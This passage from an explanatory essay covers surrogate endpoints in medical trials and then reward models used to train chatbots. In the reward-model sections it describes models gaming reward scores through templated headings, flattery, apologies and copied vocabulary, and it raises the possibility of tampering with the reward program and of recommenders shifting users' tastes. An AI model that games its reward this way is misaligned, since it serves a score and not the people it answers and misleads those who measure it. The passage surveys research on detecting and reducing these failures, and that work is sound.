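Arguably the most important reason, in their view, is that doctors change treatment in response to the surrogate. In an invented example, a new drug clears the cancer in 60% of patients and an old one in 40%. Without further treatment, 90% of the patients whose cancer clears survive, and 70% of the others do, so the new drug raises survival from 78% to 82%. But if doctors give everyone whose cancer did not clear an extra treatment that raises their survival to 85%, overall survival is 87% with the old drug and 88% with the new one, and the new drug's advantage shrinks from four percentage points to one.

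The extra treatment is downstream of the surrogate, so the surrogate can still be a bottleneck for the choice of drug, but improving it is worth less than before. Buyse and colleagues note that better later treatments can weaken agreement in this way, which may help explain the fall from 0.98 to 0.46 in bowel cancer.

The FDA accepts the clearing of breast cancer before surgery as a basis for accelerated approval. As of 2022, it still required evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position ambiguous in terms of surrogacy but tenable in clinical practice.

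These R² figures don't measure how often reversals happen. If a drug's effect on overall survival always equalled its effect on progression minus three months, R² would be 1, but a drug that delayed progression by two months would shorten survival by one month. R² could also be close to 0 even if every treatment helped patients. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) likewise point out in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that the risk of a reversal depends on the sizes of the two effects as well as on how closely they agree.

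Other failures may go undetected, because a reversal comes to light only if researchers keep tracking patients' outcomes after the surrogate has improved. Fleming and Powers point out that trials of surrogates tend to be smaller and shorter, so they give less information about safety. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, won accelerated approval because it reduced relapses in short trials. Doctors discovered only after it reached the market that it could cause an often fatal brain disease. It was then hard to judge whether the benefit justified the risk, because the trials had not shown whether the drug helped patients keep their ability to walk.

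## Testing whether an effect runs through the proxy

Researchers who measure both the proxy and the target in a trial can see whether the treatment moved them in the same direction. These measurements can also help them estimate how much of the treatment's effect on the target went through the proxy. If all of it did, measuring only the proxy might be enough in a later trial.

### Prentice's criterion

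The best-known test comes from the statistician Ross Prentice, who published criteria for surrogates in 1989. As Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) state the central one in *The Surrogate Index*, the treatment and the outcome must be independent once we know the surrogate:

```
Pr(T | P, treated) = Pr(T | P, untreated)
```

If a treatment can affect the target only through the proxy, and nothing else affects both the proxy and the target, then treated and untreated people with the same proxy value must do equally well on average in a randomised trial. Researchers can check this in any trial that records the treatment, the proxy and the target, although a small trial may miss a real difference.

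An unmeasured common cause can make the test give the wrong answer in either direction. As an invented example, suppose a farm spreads fertiliser on randomly chosen plots. Half of the plots have damp soil, which nobody records. Fertiliser adds 1 square metre of leaf to a plot, and so does damp soil. Each square metre of leaf adds 1 kilogram of grain, and damp soil adds another kilogram by a separate route. The table shows the yield in two versions of the example:

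| Plot | Leaf area | Yield if fertiliser acts only through the leaves | Yield if fertiliser also adds 1 kg directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, no fertiliser | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dry, fertiliser | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Damp, no fertiliser | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Damp, fertiliser | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In the first version, all of fertiliser's effect on yield runs through leaf area, but the test wrongly shows a direct effect. Among plots with 6 square metres of leaf, the fertilised ones yield 1 kilogram less, as if fertiliser did direct harm. This is because a fertilised plot with that leaf area must be dry, while an unfertilised one must be damp. In the second version, half of fertiliser's effect bypasses the leaves, but the test shows no direct effect, because that effect happens to equal the advantage that damp soil gives the unfertilised plots.

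A false pass does no harm as long as the farm only uses fertiliser. In the second version, each extra square metre of leaf goes with 2 more kilograms of grain, which is also what the farm gains by fertilising a plot. The false pass becomes a problem when the farm tries something else, such as a net that keeps insects off the leaves. The net might also add a square metre of leaf, but it would add only 1 kilogram of grain.

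Recording the soil would solve this if leaf area also varied for unrelated reasons, because the farm could then compare fertilised and unfertilised plots with the same soil and leaf area. Later versions of the criterion allow this kind of adjustment. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) requires independence only among people who match on both the surrogate and their recorded characteristics before treatment, though unrecorded characteristics can still make the test misleading.

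### How much of the effect the proxy explains

Few proxies carry an effect completely, so researchers often estimate a share instead. Knowlton and Parast (2026), in *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners*, give the usual definition:

```
proportion explained = 1 − residual effect / total effect
```

To find the residual effect, one compares treated and untreated people with the same proxy value, then averages the differences over the proxy values of the untreated group. In a linear model with no hidden common causes, this effect equals the direct effect.

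The earlier example of body weight and disease shows how the proportion varies. Each action below reduces body weight by 2 kilograms, which by itself prevents 6 cases per 10,000 people. The slimming drugs are new inventions.

| Action | Change in cases through weight | Change by other routes | Total | Proportion explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise programme | −6 | −4 | −10 | 0.6 |
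| Slimming drug, mild side effects | −6 | +2 | −4 | 1.5 |
| Slimming drug, worse side effects | −6 | +5.9 | −0.1 | 60 |
| Smoking | −6 | +30 | +24 | −0.25 |

The proportion is a true share only when both kinds of path affect the goal in the same direction, as they do for exercise. It exceeds 1 when the direct effect cancels part of the benefit that comes through the proxy, and it falls below 0 when the direct effect outweighs that benefit. A value outside the range from 0 to 1 can therefore be a useful warning that the two effects oppose each other. When the total effect is close to zero, as with the worse slimming drug, a small error in measuring it changes the proportion greatly.

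Hidden common causes distort the proportion as they distort Prentice's test. On the farm, only plots with 6 square metres of leaf allow a comparison. Those plots give a proportion of 2 in the first version, where the true value is 1, and 1 in the second, where the true value is a half. To rule out this distortion, Knowlton and Parast need assumptions about how each person would have responded to the treatment they did not receive, and nobody can observe that response.

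They are mainly concerned that a proxy may work for some people and not for others. Suppose a treatment improves the target by 10 units in everybody. For 90% of people all 10 units come through the proxy, but for the rest only 2 do. The proportion of the effect that runs through the proxy is 0.92 overall, but it will be 0.2 if the next trial enrols only people of the second kind. Their method estimates the proportion separately for people with different characteristics, so that researchers can see for whom the proxy is strong enough to use.

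A high proportion also gives little protection when the treatment changes. All four actions in the table have the same effect on the same proxy and differ only in what they do by other routes. Even a trial that measured the exercise programme's 0.6 exactly would provide no information about what smoke does to the lungs. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* goes further and calls it arguably irrelevant whether the conditions that exclude a reversal hold in the study used to validate the surrogate, because what matters is whether a reversal will happen in the new study.

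### Prediction across patients and across trials

A proxy can predict which patients will do well, and it can predict which treatments will do well. A linear model shows why these are separate abilities. Suppose the treatment in trial *j* raises the proxy by *a*ⱼ and has a direct effect of *d*ⱼ on the target, while each extra unit of the proxy adds *b*:

```
patients within one arm:   each extra unit of P goes with b more of T
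comparison of trials:      effect on T in trial j = b × aj + dj
```

Everyone in the treated arm of a trial has had the same treatment, so the direct effect adds the same amount to each patient's outcome. Comparing those patients can't reveal that effect, however many there are. (A hidden common cause would also distort *b*.) This is why the disappearance of a breast tumour can be a very good predictor of how a patient will do but of little help in comparing drugs.

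To predict a new treatment's effect on the target from its effect on the proxy, researchers need to know something about *d*. Past trials of other treatments at least show how large direct effects tend to be. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* describes a decision rule based on such trials, the *surrogate threshold effect*. This is the smallest improvement in the proxy from which researchers can predict a worthwhile effect on the target, or at least one that isn't harmful.

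Suppose *b* is 1 and the direct effects in past trials were roughly normal, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. A new treatment that raises the proxy by 1 unit is as likely to lower the target as to raise it. A treatment must raise the proxy by about 3 units to have a 97.5% chance of not lowering the target.

The calculation needs many trials, and it assumes that the new treatment's direct effect comes from the same distribution as those of earlier treatments. That assumption may be reasonable for the sixth drug of a familiar class, but it would be much less so for the first drug that works in a new way.

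### The surrogate index

When an action affects the target by several routes, researchers can measure a proxy on each. The surrogate index of Athey and colleagues combines such short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. It uses data from an experiment that includes treatment status and the short-term measures but ends too early to measure the long-term outcome. It also uses a second dataset that contains the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but need not include who was treated.

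The method has three steps:

1. In the second data set, work out how the short-term measures and people's initial characteristics predict the long-term outcome.
2. Use this formula to calculate a predicted outcome, the index, for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average index of the treated and untreated groups.

In the linear case, the predicted effect is the sum of the treatment's effects on each measure, each multiplied by that measure's weight in the prediction. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and each maths point goes with $100 of later annual earnings and each reading point with $300, the predicted effect is $1,000 a year.

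The result equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random, given people's recorded characteristics. The short-term measures must jointly satisfy Prentice's criterion. They must also predict the outcome in the same way in both data sets. Athey and colleagues call this third assumption comparability and say that earlier work on surrogates had left it unstated. Because one data set lacks the long-term outcome and the other lacks the treatment, these assumptions cannot be tested with the data.

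Prentice's criterion is more plausible with several measures than with one. If schooling raises wages through mathematical, language and social skills, the three together form a separating set, though no single skill is a bottleneck. Extra measures also help when the true bottleneck can only be measured imperfectly. Among pupils with the same exam mark, the better-taught ones probably still have better skills, so a single mark doesn't satisfy the criterion. Comparing pupils with the same marks on two exams reduces this difference in skills.

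An example close to Goodhart's law comes from advertising. In records of informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. An analyst who judges new advertisements by clicks alone will overrate clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Including the time people spend on the website reduces the error until somebody designs an advertisement to increase that time too.

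Athey and colleagues also show that if the treatment changes the outcome by at most *c* among people with the same short-term measures, and the other assumptions hold, the index's error is at most *c*. Without such a limit, and with an outcome that can take any value, the data are consistent with an error of any size. The index can still be used to measure the treatment's effect on the index itself, but not necessarily its effect on the outcome.

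### The job-training test

They tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial had followed participants for 36 quarters (nine years). In Riverside, where staff urged people to take any job they could find, the programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results for Riverside's 5,445 participants and tried to recover the 6.4 from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. For the second data set, they used 13,725 people at three other sites and ignored who had been in the programme. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

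| Quarters of data | Surrogate index (percentage points) | Naive estimate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

The naive estimate was too high because the programme's effect faded. The estimate took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the true figure. The index was only 0.3 points off with six quarters of data.

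The index's standard error at that point was 0.5, less than half that of the nine-year measurement. The paper's abstract gives a smaller reduction, 35%. But a standard error measures only sampling noise. With one quarter of data, the index had a standard error of 0.2 but was wrong by more than 5 points.

The test is encouraging, partly because the sites differed a good deal. For instance, about 52% of Riverside's participants were white, against 31% elsewhere. However, some of the agreement was built in, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. The researchers could also tell that six quarters were enough only because they had data for all 36. They suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers have some grounds for choosing one.

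### Estimating the risk of a reversal

The surrogate index assumes that the old link between proxy and target still holds. The resilience approach described earlier instead tries many altered versions of the curves linking the two and counts how often they imply harm.

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* applies this to two HIV trials that compared three-drug treatments with two-drug treatments. The surrogate was the change over 24 weeks in the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The earlier trial provided both measures for 830 patients, while the later one provided only CD4 counts, for 352 patients.

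Only 1.4% of the altered curves implied that three drugs were worse. The paper also reports a *resilience bound*, the effect that all but the worst 10% of the versions exceed. It was 0.41, which is above zero, so the risk of a reversal looks low. But nobody can check this, because the later trial's data include no virus measurements.

The answer depends on how far researchers let the curves stray and how wide a range of surrogate values they let each deviation affect. Wide deviations matter more because they don't average out. Working back from the published figures with the paper's formula suggests that letting the curves stray twice as far would raise the 1.4% to roughly 14% and push the bound below zero. The paper therefore maps the *resilience set*, which contains every combination of settings that keeps the bound at or above zero, so readers can judge whether the deviations they consider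 realistic fall inside it.

A single earlier study gives no clear way to estimate the settings from data. The meta-analytic extension, *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework*, estimates them from how much the curves vary across several completed studies, but it assumes that the curves in every study, including the new one, are independent draws from the same family. The curves for a new drug with an unfamiliar side effect could easily fall outside that family. The theory behind the estimates also relies on a large number of studies, and many surrogates have only a few.

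### Planning for the worst case

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap in the data. Nobody receives both the treatment and the alternative, so a trial can't show whether the treatment improved the target in the same people whose proxy it improved. Many pairings of individual effects on the proxy and the target fit the same results.

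In its simplest form, the method predicts each person's effect on the target by multiplying their effect on the proxy by a number. It uses the number that predicts best under the least favourable pairing of the two effects it allows. Zero would mean ignoring the proxy, so the number shrinks towards zero when some pairing would make the proxy misleading. A score between 0 and 1 gives a cautious estimate of how much of the variation in individual effects the proxy explains.

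They tried this on kidney trials, using the 18-month change in filtration rate (how fast the kidneys filter blood) as a surrogate for the two-year change. They estimated the multiplier separately from each of three trials, then used each estimate to predict the effect of a very-low-protein diet in a fourth trial with 255 patients. The measured effect on the two-year change in that trial was 1.66, with a standard error of 0.72.

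| Trial used for learning | Patients | Score | Predicted effect (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDRD-A (low-protein diet) | 584 | 0.28 | 2.34 (2.75) |
| DAPA-CKD (dapagliflozin) | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.25 (0.72) |
| ALTITUDE (aliskiren) | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.00 (2.17) |

The largest trial, ALTITUDE, gave no usable prediction. Its zero means that the trial offers no safe grounds for relying on the surrogate, and is not evidence that the diet does nothing. A less cautious method, which assumes that the results in the two arms are unrelated after accounting for patients' characteristics, predicted 3.88 from the same trial, with a standard error of 8.42.

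This was a fairly easy case, because the surrogate and the outcome are the same measurement taken six months apart. The method also assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of surrogates and outcomes in both populations, with and without treatment. This assumption is hard to believe when one trial tests a kidney drug and the other tests a diet.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues say that their guarantee does not by itself exclude the ordinary surrogate paradox. It concerns the average product of each person's two effects, which can be positive even when the average effects have opposite signs. In the shift rota described earlier, workers who slept longer became more alert and those who slept less became less alert, so the average product is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46. Average sleep still rose while average alertness fell.

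### Measuring the target in some people

Researchers can avoid many of these assumptions by measuring the target for some participants in the new study. Liu, Levis and colleagues combine these measurements with surrogate measurements from all participants. They compare an estimate that doesn't rely on Prentice's criterion with several that do, each based on a different set of surrogates. Their procedure then picks the estimate with the smallest expected error, counting both noise and bias. If a set of surrogates misses part of the effect, its estimate will tend to differ from the one that doesn't rely on the criterion, which makes the procedure less likely to pick it.

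This requires that, among people with the same characteristics, treatment and surrogate values, whether someone's outcome is missing does not depend on the outcome itself. A trial would break that condition if patients dropped out because they had become too ill to attend, and their earlier surrogate values had not predicted it.

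## Reward models that capture part of what people want

Companies that train chatbots also have too few measurements of the outcome they care about. People can judge only a small share of a language model's answers, so developers train a second model to predict those judgements and optimise the language model for the predicted score instead.

### From comparisons to a score

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

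1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers.
2. People look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It is often a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score.
4. They adjust the language model's parameters so that its answers get higher scores.

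The reward model turns two scores, r1 and r2, into a prediction:

```
Pr(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))
```

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The last step maximises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. A simpler way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

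A simplified causal graph might have these arrows:

- parameters → accuracy, warnings, headings, flattery
- accuracy, warnings, headings → worth of the answer
- accuracy, headings, flattery → reward score

The parameters are the action variables and worth is the target. No arrow runs from the score to worth, so the score is like the figure in the factory's report. Headings are a mid-chain proxy because they help readers and raise the score. Warnings are a parallel node and do not affect the score.

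The score can therefore rise without the answers improving as much, in at least three ways. The model might add headings that leave less room for warnings, just as the smaller mould reduced the size of the nails. It might add flattery, which accompanied good answers in the training data but didn't make them good. Or it might tamper with the score directly, like a manager who reports a false figure.

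### The rise and fall of the true score

Testing a reward model against real people is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

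The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

```
best-of-n sampling:      d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning:  d(α − β log d)
```

The starting model has a gold score of zero. With best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The formulas imply net harm only after the score returns to zero, because between the peak and that point the model has lost only part of its gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

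Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. A larger language model started from a higher gold score but did not widen the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early.

In the simplest model of independent noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and his co-authors therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the training data. They use answer length to illustrate two failures. In the causal case described earlier, length is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. In the extremal case, longer answers are better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length. The experiment tracked overall scores, so it doesn't show how much length or any other feature contributed to the fall.

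This experiment also used the gold model's score as its target. If human judges prefer answers that merely look right, optimisation can go wrong in another way that the experiment didn't cover.

### Which failure do recent experiments show?

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in other settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the problem, but that each round helps less than the last.

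An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. Such a score still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by it does no harm.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence of crowding out in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained small open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) to answer medical and science questions. A cheap language model determined the reward by marking each answer against a checklist for that question. Some items were specific to the question, while others were general, such as whether the answer was well organised. Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one both graded answers to a separate set of questions.

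For the largest model's medical answers, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. Meanwhile, the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. These declines are measured from a peak, so they don't show that training left the models worse than they started.

Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the maximum length. Headings help readers, but filling an answer of limited length with them leaves less room for content.

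Yang and colleagues then tried leaving out a random part of each checklist at every training step, so that no template would earn points every time. The table shows how often the largest model's science answers satisfied the stronger judge at step 600:

| Type of checklist item | Full checklist | About half the items left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
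| Impact | 48.9% | 58.0% |
| Examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |

The analytical items improved most, as one would expect if templates had been crowding out analysis. But with the change, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full checklist.

The templates may also have caused the weaker judge to pass items wrongly. In the medical run with the full checklist, about 40% of all items passed the weaker judge but should have failed according to the stronger one. In those cases only the recorded measure of the feature had improved, not the feature itself. These errors explain the gap between the judges but not why the stronger judge's score fell, so something else probably got worse. However, the stronger judge is also a model, and its errors might change as the answers change.

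Other cases are harder to classify. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. Its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, but its reward did not fall. Searching could be a mid-chain proxy, because it can help a model find the right answer. Doubling the maximum length did not fix the drop in correct answers, so running out of space doesn't fully explain it.

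*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives clearer evidence of net harm because it compares a legal model before and after training on the same 320 test questions. The model's answers changed from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Citations can support a legal argument, but jargon may only make it sound expert. However, the paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", which suggests that the model may have lost accuracy by avoiding definite answers, not because citations displaced its reasoning.

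In two cases, the measured feature seems more to accompany good answers than to make them good. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a prompt change raised the match between a model's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept producing apologies until training collapsed. An apology adds little to most answers, but apologies that fill an answer can also crowd out its content.

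Researchers did not trace the higher score in any of these cases to a model altering the program that computes it. Gao and his co-authors thought their own models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models.

To tell whether features such as headings crowd out other qualities or merely appear alongside changes in them, researchers have to intervene on the features. For example, they could delete the headings from finished answers and have a strong judge grade the answers again. If the grades fell, the headings had contributed to the original grades.

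In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such deletions to measure how much each feature affects a reward model's score. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.49, so testing one feature at a time can greatly understate their joint effect.

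### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

Causal reward modelling aims to stop reward models from rewarding features that merely accompany worth. In the method of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, developers have to name the unwanted feature in advance:

1. They choose a feature, such as length, and sort the answers into groups by it.
2. They train the reward model on human choices as usual.
3. During training, they add a penalty when the distribution of scores differs between groups.

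```
loss = usual loss + λ × differences between the groups' scores
```

The measure of difference, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares averages of many functions of the scores, so it can detect a difference in spread even when the average scores are equal.

Ideally, an answer's length alone would not affect its score. It is hard to write two answers that differ only in length, so the penalty instead makes scores statistically independent of length. But if informative answers tend to be longer, accurate scores would be correlated with length, and the penalty would make the reward model less accurate. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which allows preferred answers to be longer overall.

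Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with Meta's open model Llama 3 8B. For one test, they built 1,727 examples in which "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer the other 20%. For another, they altered sets of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. They also measured discrimination between demographic groups.

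| Test | Ordinary reward model | Penalty across all answers | Conditional penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts for which all 50 answers used the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy on restaurant reviews that mention the concept | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| Accuracy on film reviews that mention the concept | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| Discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

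The review figures are averages over three concepts. The conditional penalty was best at suppressing the phrase but made the classification of film reviews much worse, so neither version is best for everything. In the phrase test, the user suggested the correct answer, so agreeing was accurate. The result shows that the penalty suppressed a phrase, but not that it made the model more truthful.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the qualities that should matter. Their method, Crome, doesn't require a list of unwanted features:

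1. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. This teaches the reward model to ignore differences in style when neither answer is relevant.
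4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model judged wrongly or was unsure about, and add them to the original comparisons.

The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. The original comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, one version built on Google's Gemma 2 9B improved from 81.2% to 87.8%. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1% on safety and from 85.9% to 94.4% on reasoning, but fell from 97.9% to 97.5% on ordinary chat. When the researchers used each reward model to choose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 22%.

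### When a relevant feature is missing

Suppose an answer has room for ten lines, which can contain facts, warnings or flattery, and its worth is the square root of the number of lines of facts plus the square root of the number of lines of warnings. The reward model's score is the sum of the square roots of the line counts for whichever features it rewards.

| What the score rewards | Facts | Warnings | Flattery | Worth |
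| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet (starting model) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Facts and flattery | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Facts only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Facts and warnings | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |

Removing flattery from the score raises the answer's worth from 2.24 to 3.16, which is still lower than before any optimisation. Only a score that includes warnings prevents net harm.

Removing an unwanted feature can also do damage if it was indirectly supporting a missing one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues forecast the effect of changing a reward model with this formula:

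```
change in a feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, change in score)
```

The covariance is taken over different answers to the same prompt, and κ depends on the training. Removing a bonus of *p* per word changes an answer's score by −*p* times its length. The formula predicts that the number of warnings will change by −κ*p* times its covariance with length. If longer answers tend to contain more warnings, removing the bonus will also reduce the number of warnings.

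The researchers tested the formula by training copies of a reward model to score headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources higher or lower. After 200 steps of training, the formula correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast. In two other versions, which rewarded summaries more and headings less, 48% and 30% of answers ran to the maximum length. They excluded those two from the main analysis under a rule set in advance.

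Early results can also be misleading. Over the first 30 steps, the formula ranked the edits almost correctly by how much they widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. By step 200 the ranking had reversed, although it held for three upgrades of the reward model that were more realistic.

Crome could miss a relevant feature if the language model left it off the list of qualities. The original human comparisons might still teach the reward model about it, but the new pairs would not be designed to. Combining several reward models might not help, since they may all miss the same feature. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) reports that combining them can make training more robust but doesn't eliminate reward hacking.

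Better benchmark results may not carry over to training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models that reason before judging are more accurate on fixed tests, but usually lose this advantage when a language model is trained against them. Crome's best-of-32 test also applied fairly little optimisation pressure, equivalent to a KL divergence of about 2.5, compared with about 10 for the best-of-60,000 test in 2022.

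Another option is to strengthen a feature that the score neglects. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a training signal for how well an answer matches the intention behind the prompt, which it estimates by trying to predict the prompt from the answer. This improved a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6%. The added signal should help if the reward model was neglecting relevance, but there is no reason to expect it to restore missing warnings.

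### Rewarding effects along chosen paths

Sometimes developers can't say what value a variable should have, but don't want an agent to use it as a means to an end. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes how to find such variables by working out what an agent has an incentive to observe or control. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks which variables the agent chooses and which it tries to maximise. Arrows into a choice show what the agent knows when it chooses.

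For a single decision, the diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a causal path runs from the decision through that variable to the agent's reward. Whether the agent has that incentive depends on the equations relating the variables.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an agent only for effects along chosen paths. Consider a system that recommends articles and earns a reward for clicks:

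- choice of articles → clicks
- choice of articles → users' tastes → clicks

To exclude the path through tastes, the designers pick a default action and work out what users' tastes would be under it. They then calculate the reward for every action as if tastes had that value, while letting the other path respond normally. In this invented example, the default is mixed news:

| Articles | Clicks with unchanged tastes | Extra clicks from changed tastes | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
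| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed news | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Celebrity gossip | 11 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Outrage | 8 | 6 | 14 | 8 |

With the ordinary reward, the system chooses outrage because outrage changes people's tastes in a way that produces more clicks. The path-specific reward doesn't count those extra clicks, so the system chooses gossip. But gossip still changes tastes, because the designers removed the arrow only from the reward calculation. If outrage attracted 12 clicks from people with their present tastes, the system would choose outrage and change their tastes as much as before.

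Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Path-specific rewards slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. Preferences still changed because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random.

Leaving out a path removes the incentive to protect it as well as the incentive to exploit it, so the method is safe only if the excluded variable is *stable*, meaning that actions chosen for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. The nail factory shows what can happen otherwise. If the planners excluded the path through nail size and used the 5-gram mould as the default, they would value every nail at 5 kopecks. The 1-gram mould would then appear to produce 50,000 roubles' worth of nails, when its output is worth about 3,846 roubles.

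The program that computes an agent's reward may more plausibly be stable, since ordinary work is unlikely to rewrite it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues treat tampering with this program as a special case. One existing remedy is to judge future results with the present version of the program, so that the agent gains no reward by changing it.

Designers still need a causal graph and an estimate of what would have happened under the default action. When decisions have effects over several steps, experiments alone generally can't identify the path-specific effect, so designers have to use a simulation or make further assumptions about how the variables respond.
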